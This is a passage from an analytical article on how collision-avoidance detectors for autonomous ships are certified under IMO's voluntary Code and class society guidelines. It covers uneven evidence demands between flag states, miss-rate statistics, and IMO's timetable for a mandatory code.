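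| Stated conditions | DFFAS+ project, Japanese waters | 2021 edition of CG-0264 | None |
| Test results in the announcement | None | None | None |
| Not covered or not shown | Choice of manoeuvre; other ships and waters | Performance of the finished product | How often it misses small boats |

In all three cases, the account comes from the maker. The societies may have examined extensive test results that the makers want to keep from competitors. But a shipowner who has only the announcements cannot estimate a miss rate from them, and two certified products may have passed very different tests.

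### Room for new technology, uneven demands

DNV principal engineer Are Jørgensen defends the flexible approach in the society's article, arguing that autonomous ships involve too many new concepts for anyone to write complete requirements before the ships exist. Some developers do not know exactly what they will build until they have tried and failed, and DNV can assess a pilot phase so that they fail safely. One of the IMO Code's objectives is likewise to avoid unintended barriers to new technology.

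This argument is somewhat convincing for detectors. A standard written around daylight cameras could have discouraged makers from adding thermal imagers. Under a goal-based code, an Administration can ask for tests on whatever a particular ship is likely to meet, such as ice on one route and unlit fishing boats on another.

Two Administrations can demand very different evidence for the same detector. Suppose one accepts 59 encounters without a miss, which supports a miss rate below 5%, while the other requires 299, which supports a rate below 1%. A detector that really misses 2% of boats has a 30% chance of passing the first test and a 0.2% chance of passing the second. Both Administrations could say that a detector that passes their test provides the safety expected of a conventional ship. A shipowner who can choose a flag therefore has a reason to register with the less demanding Administration.

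The Code contains some protection against this. When a ship changes flag, its certificate becomes invalid, and the new Administration should issue another only when it is fully satisfied that the ship complies. But this helps only if the new Administration has stricter requirements than the old one, and a ship can start under the lenient flag and stay there. Coastal states can also impose their own measures, and IIMS's *DNV launches family of class notations on autonomous shipping* describes flag and coastal states as holding ultimate responsibility for approval. A ship that crosses several countries' waters may therefore face several sets of requirements.

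Classification societies can reduce some of these differences, because one society can apply the same guideline for the many flag states it works for. However, CG-0264 is DNV's own guideline, and ClassNK's requirements for Orca AI may be stricter, more lenient or about something else. A shared minimum standard for a few common targets, with a definition of an encounter and a limit on false alarms, would make certificates comparable. Administrations could still add tests for local hazards and new sensors.

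### From a voluntary code to a mandatory one

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee plans to re-establish its working group on autonomous ships at its next meeting, in December 2026. The group will draw up a framework for an experience-building phase, in which governments collect information from ships that use the Code. IMO plans to start developing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, together with a new SOLAS chapter.

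According to DNV, 2032 is the earliest date for the mandatory code, and the committee recognised that it may have to revisit the timetable. IMO also does not have to complete the experience-building phase before it adopts the code, so it could adopt binding rules before anyone has enough data to set a miss rate.

The phase's usefulness for detectors will depend on what data governments collect. IMO's road map provides for a common data template, a shared repository and several summary reports. If the template covers only accidents and fallback states, it will leave out cases where the system missed a kayak that got out of the way in time. The Code requires ships to store operational data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, but it does not specifically require them to keep camera images. To obtain miss rates, governments would have to ask shipowners to keep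 and review samples of raw video and report the results by type of boat, distance and weather.
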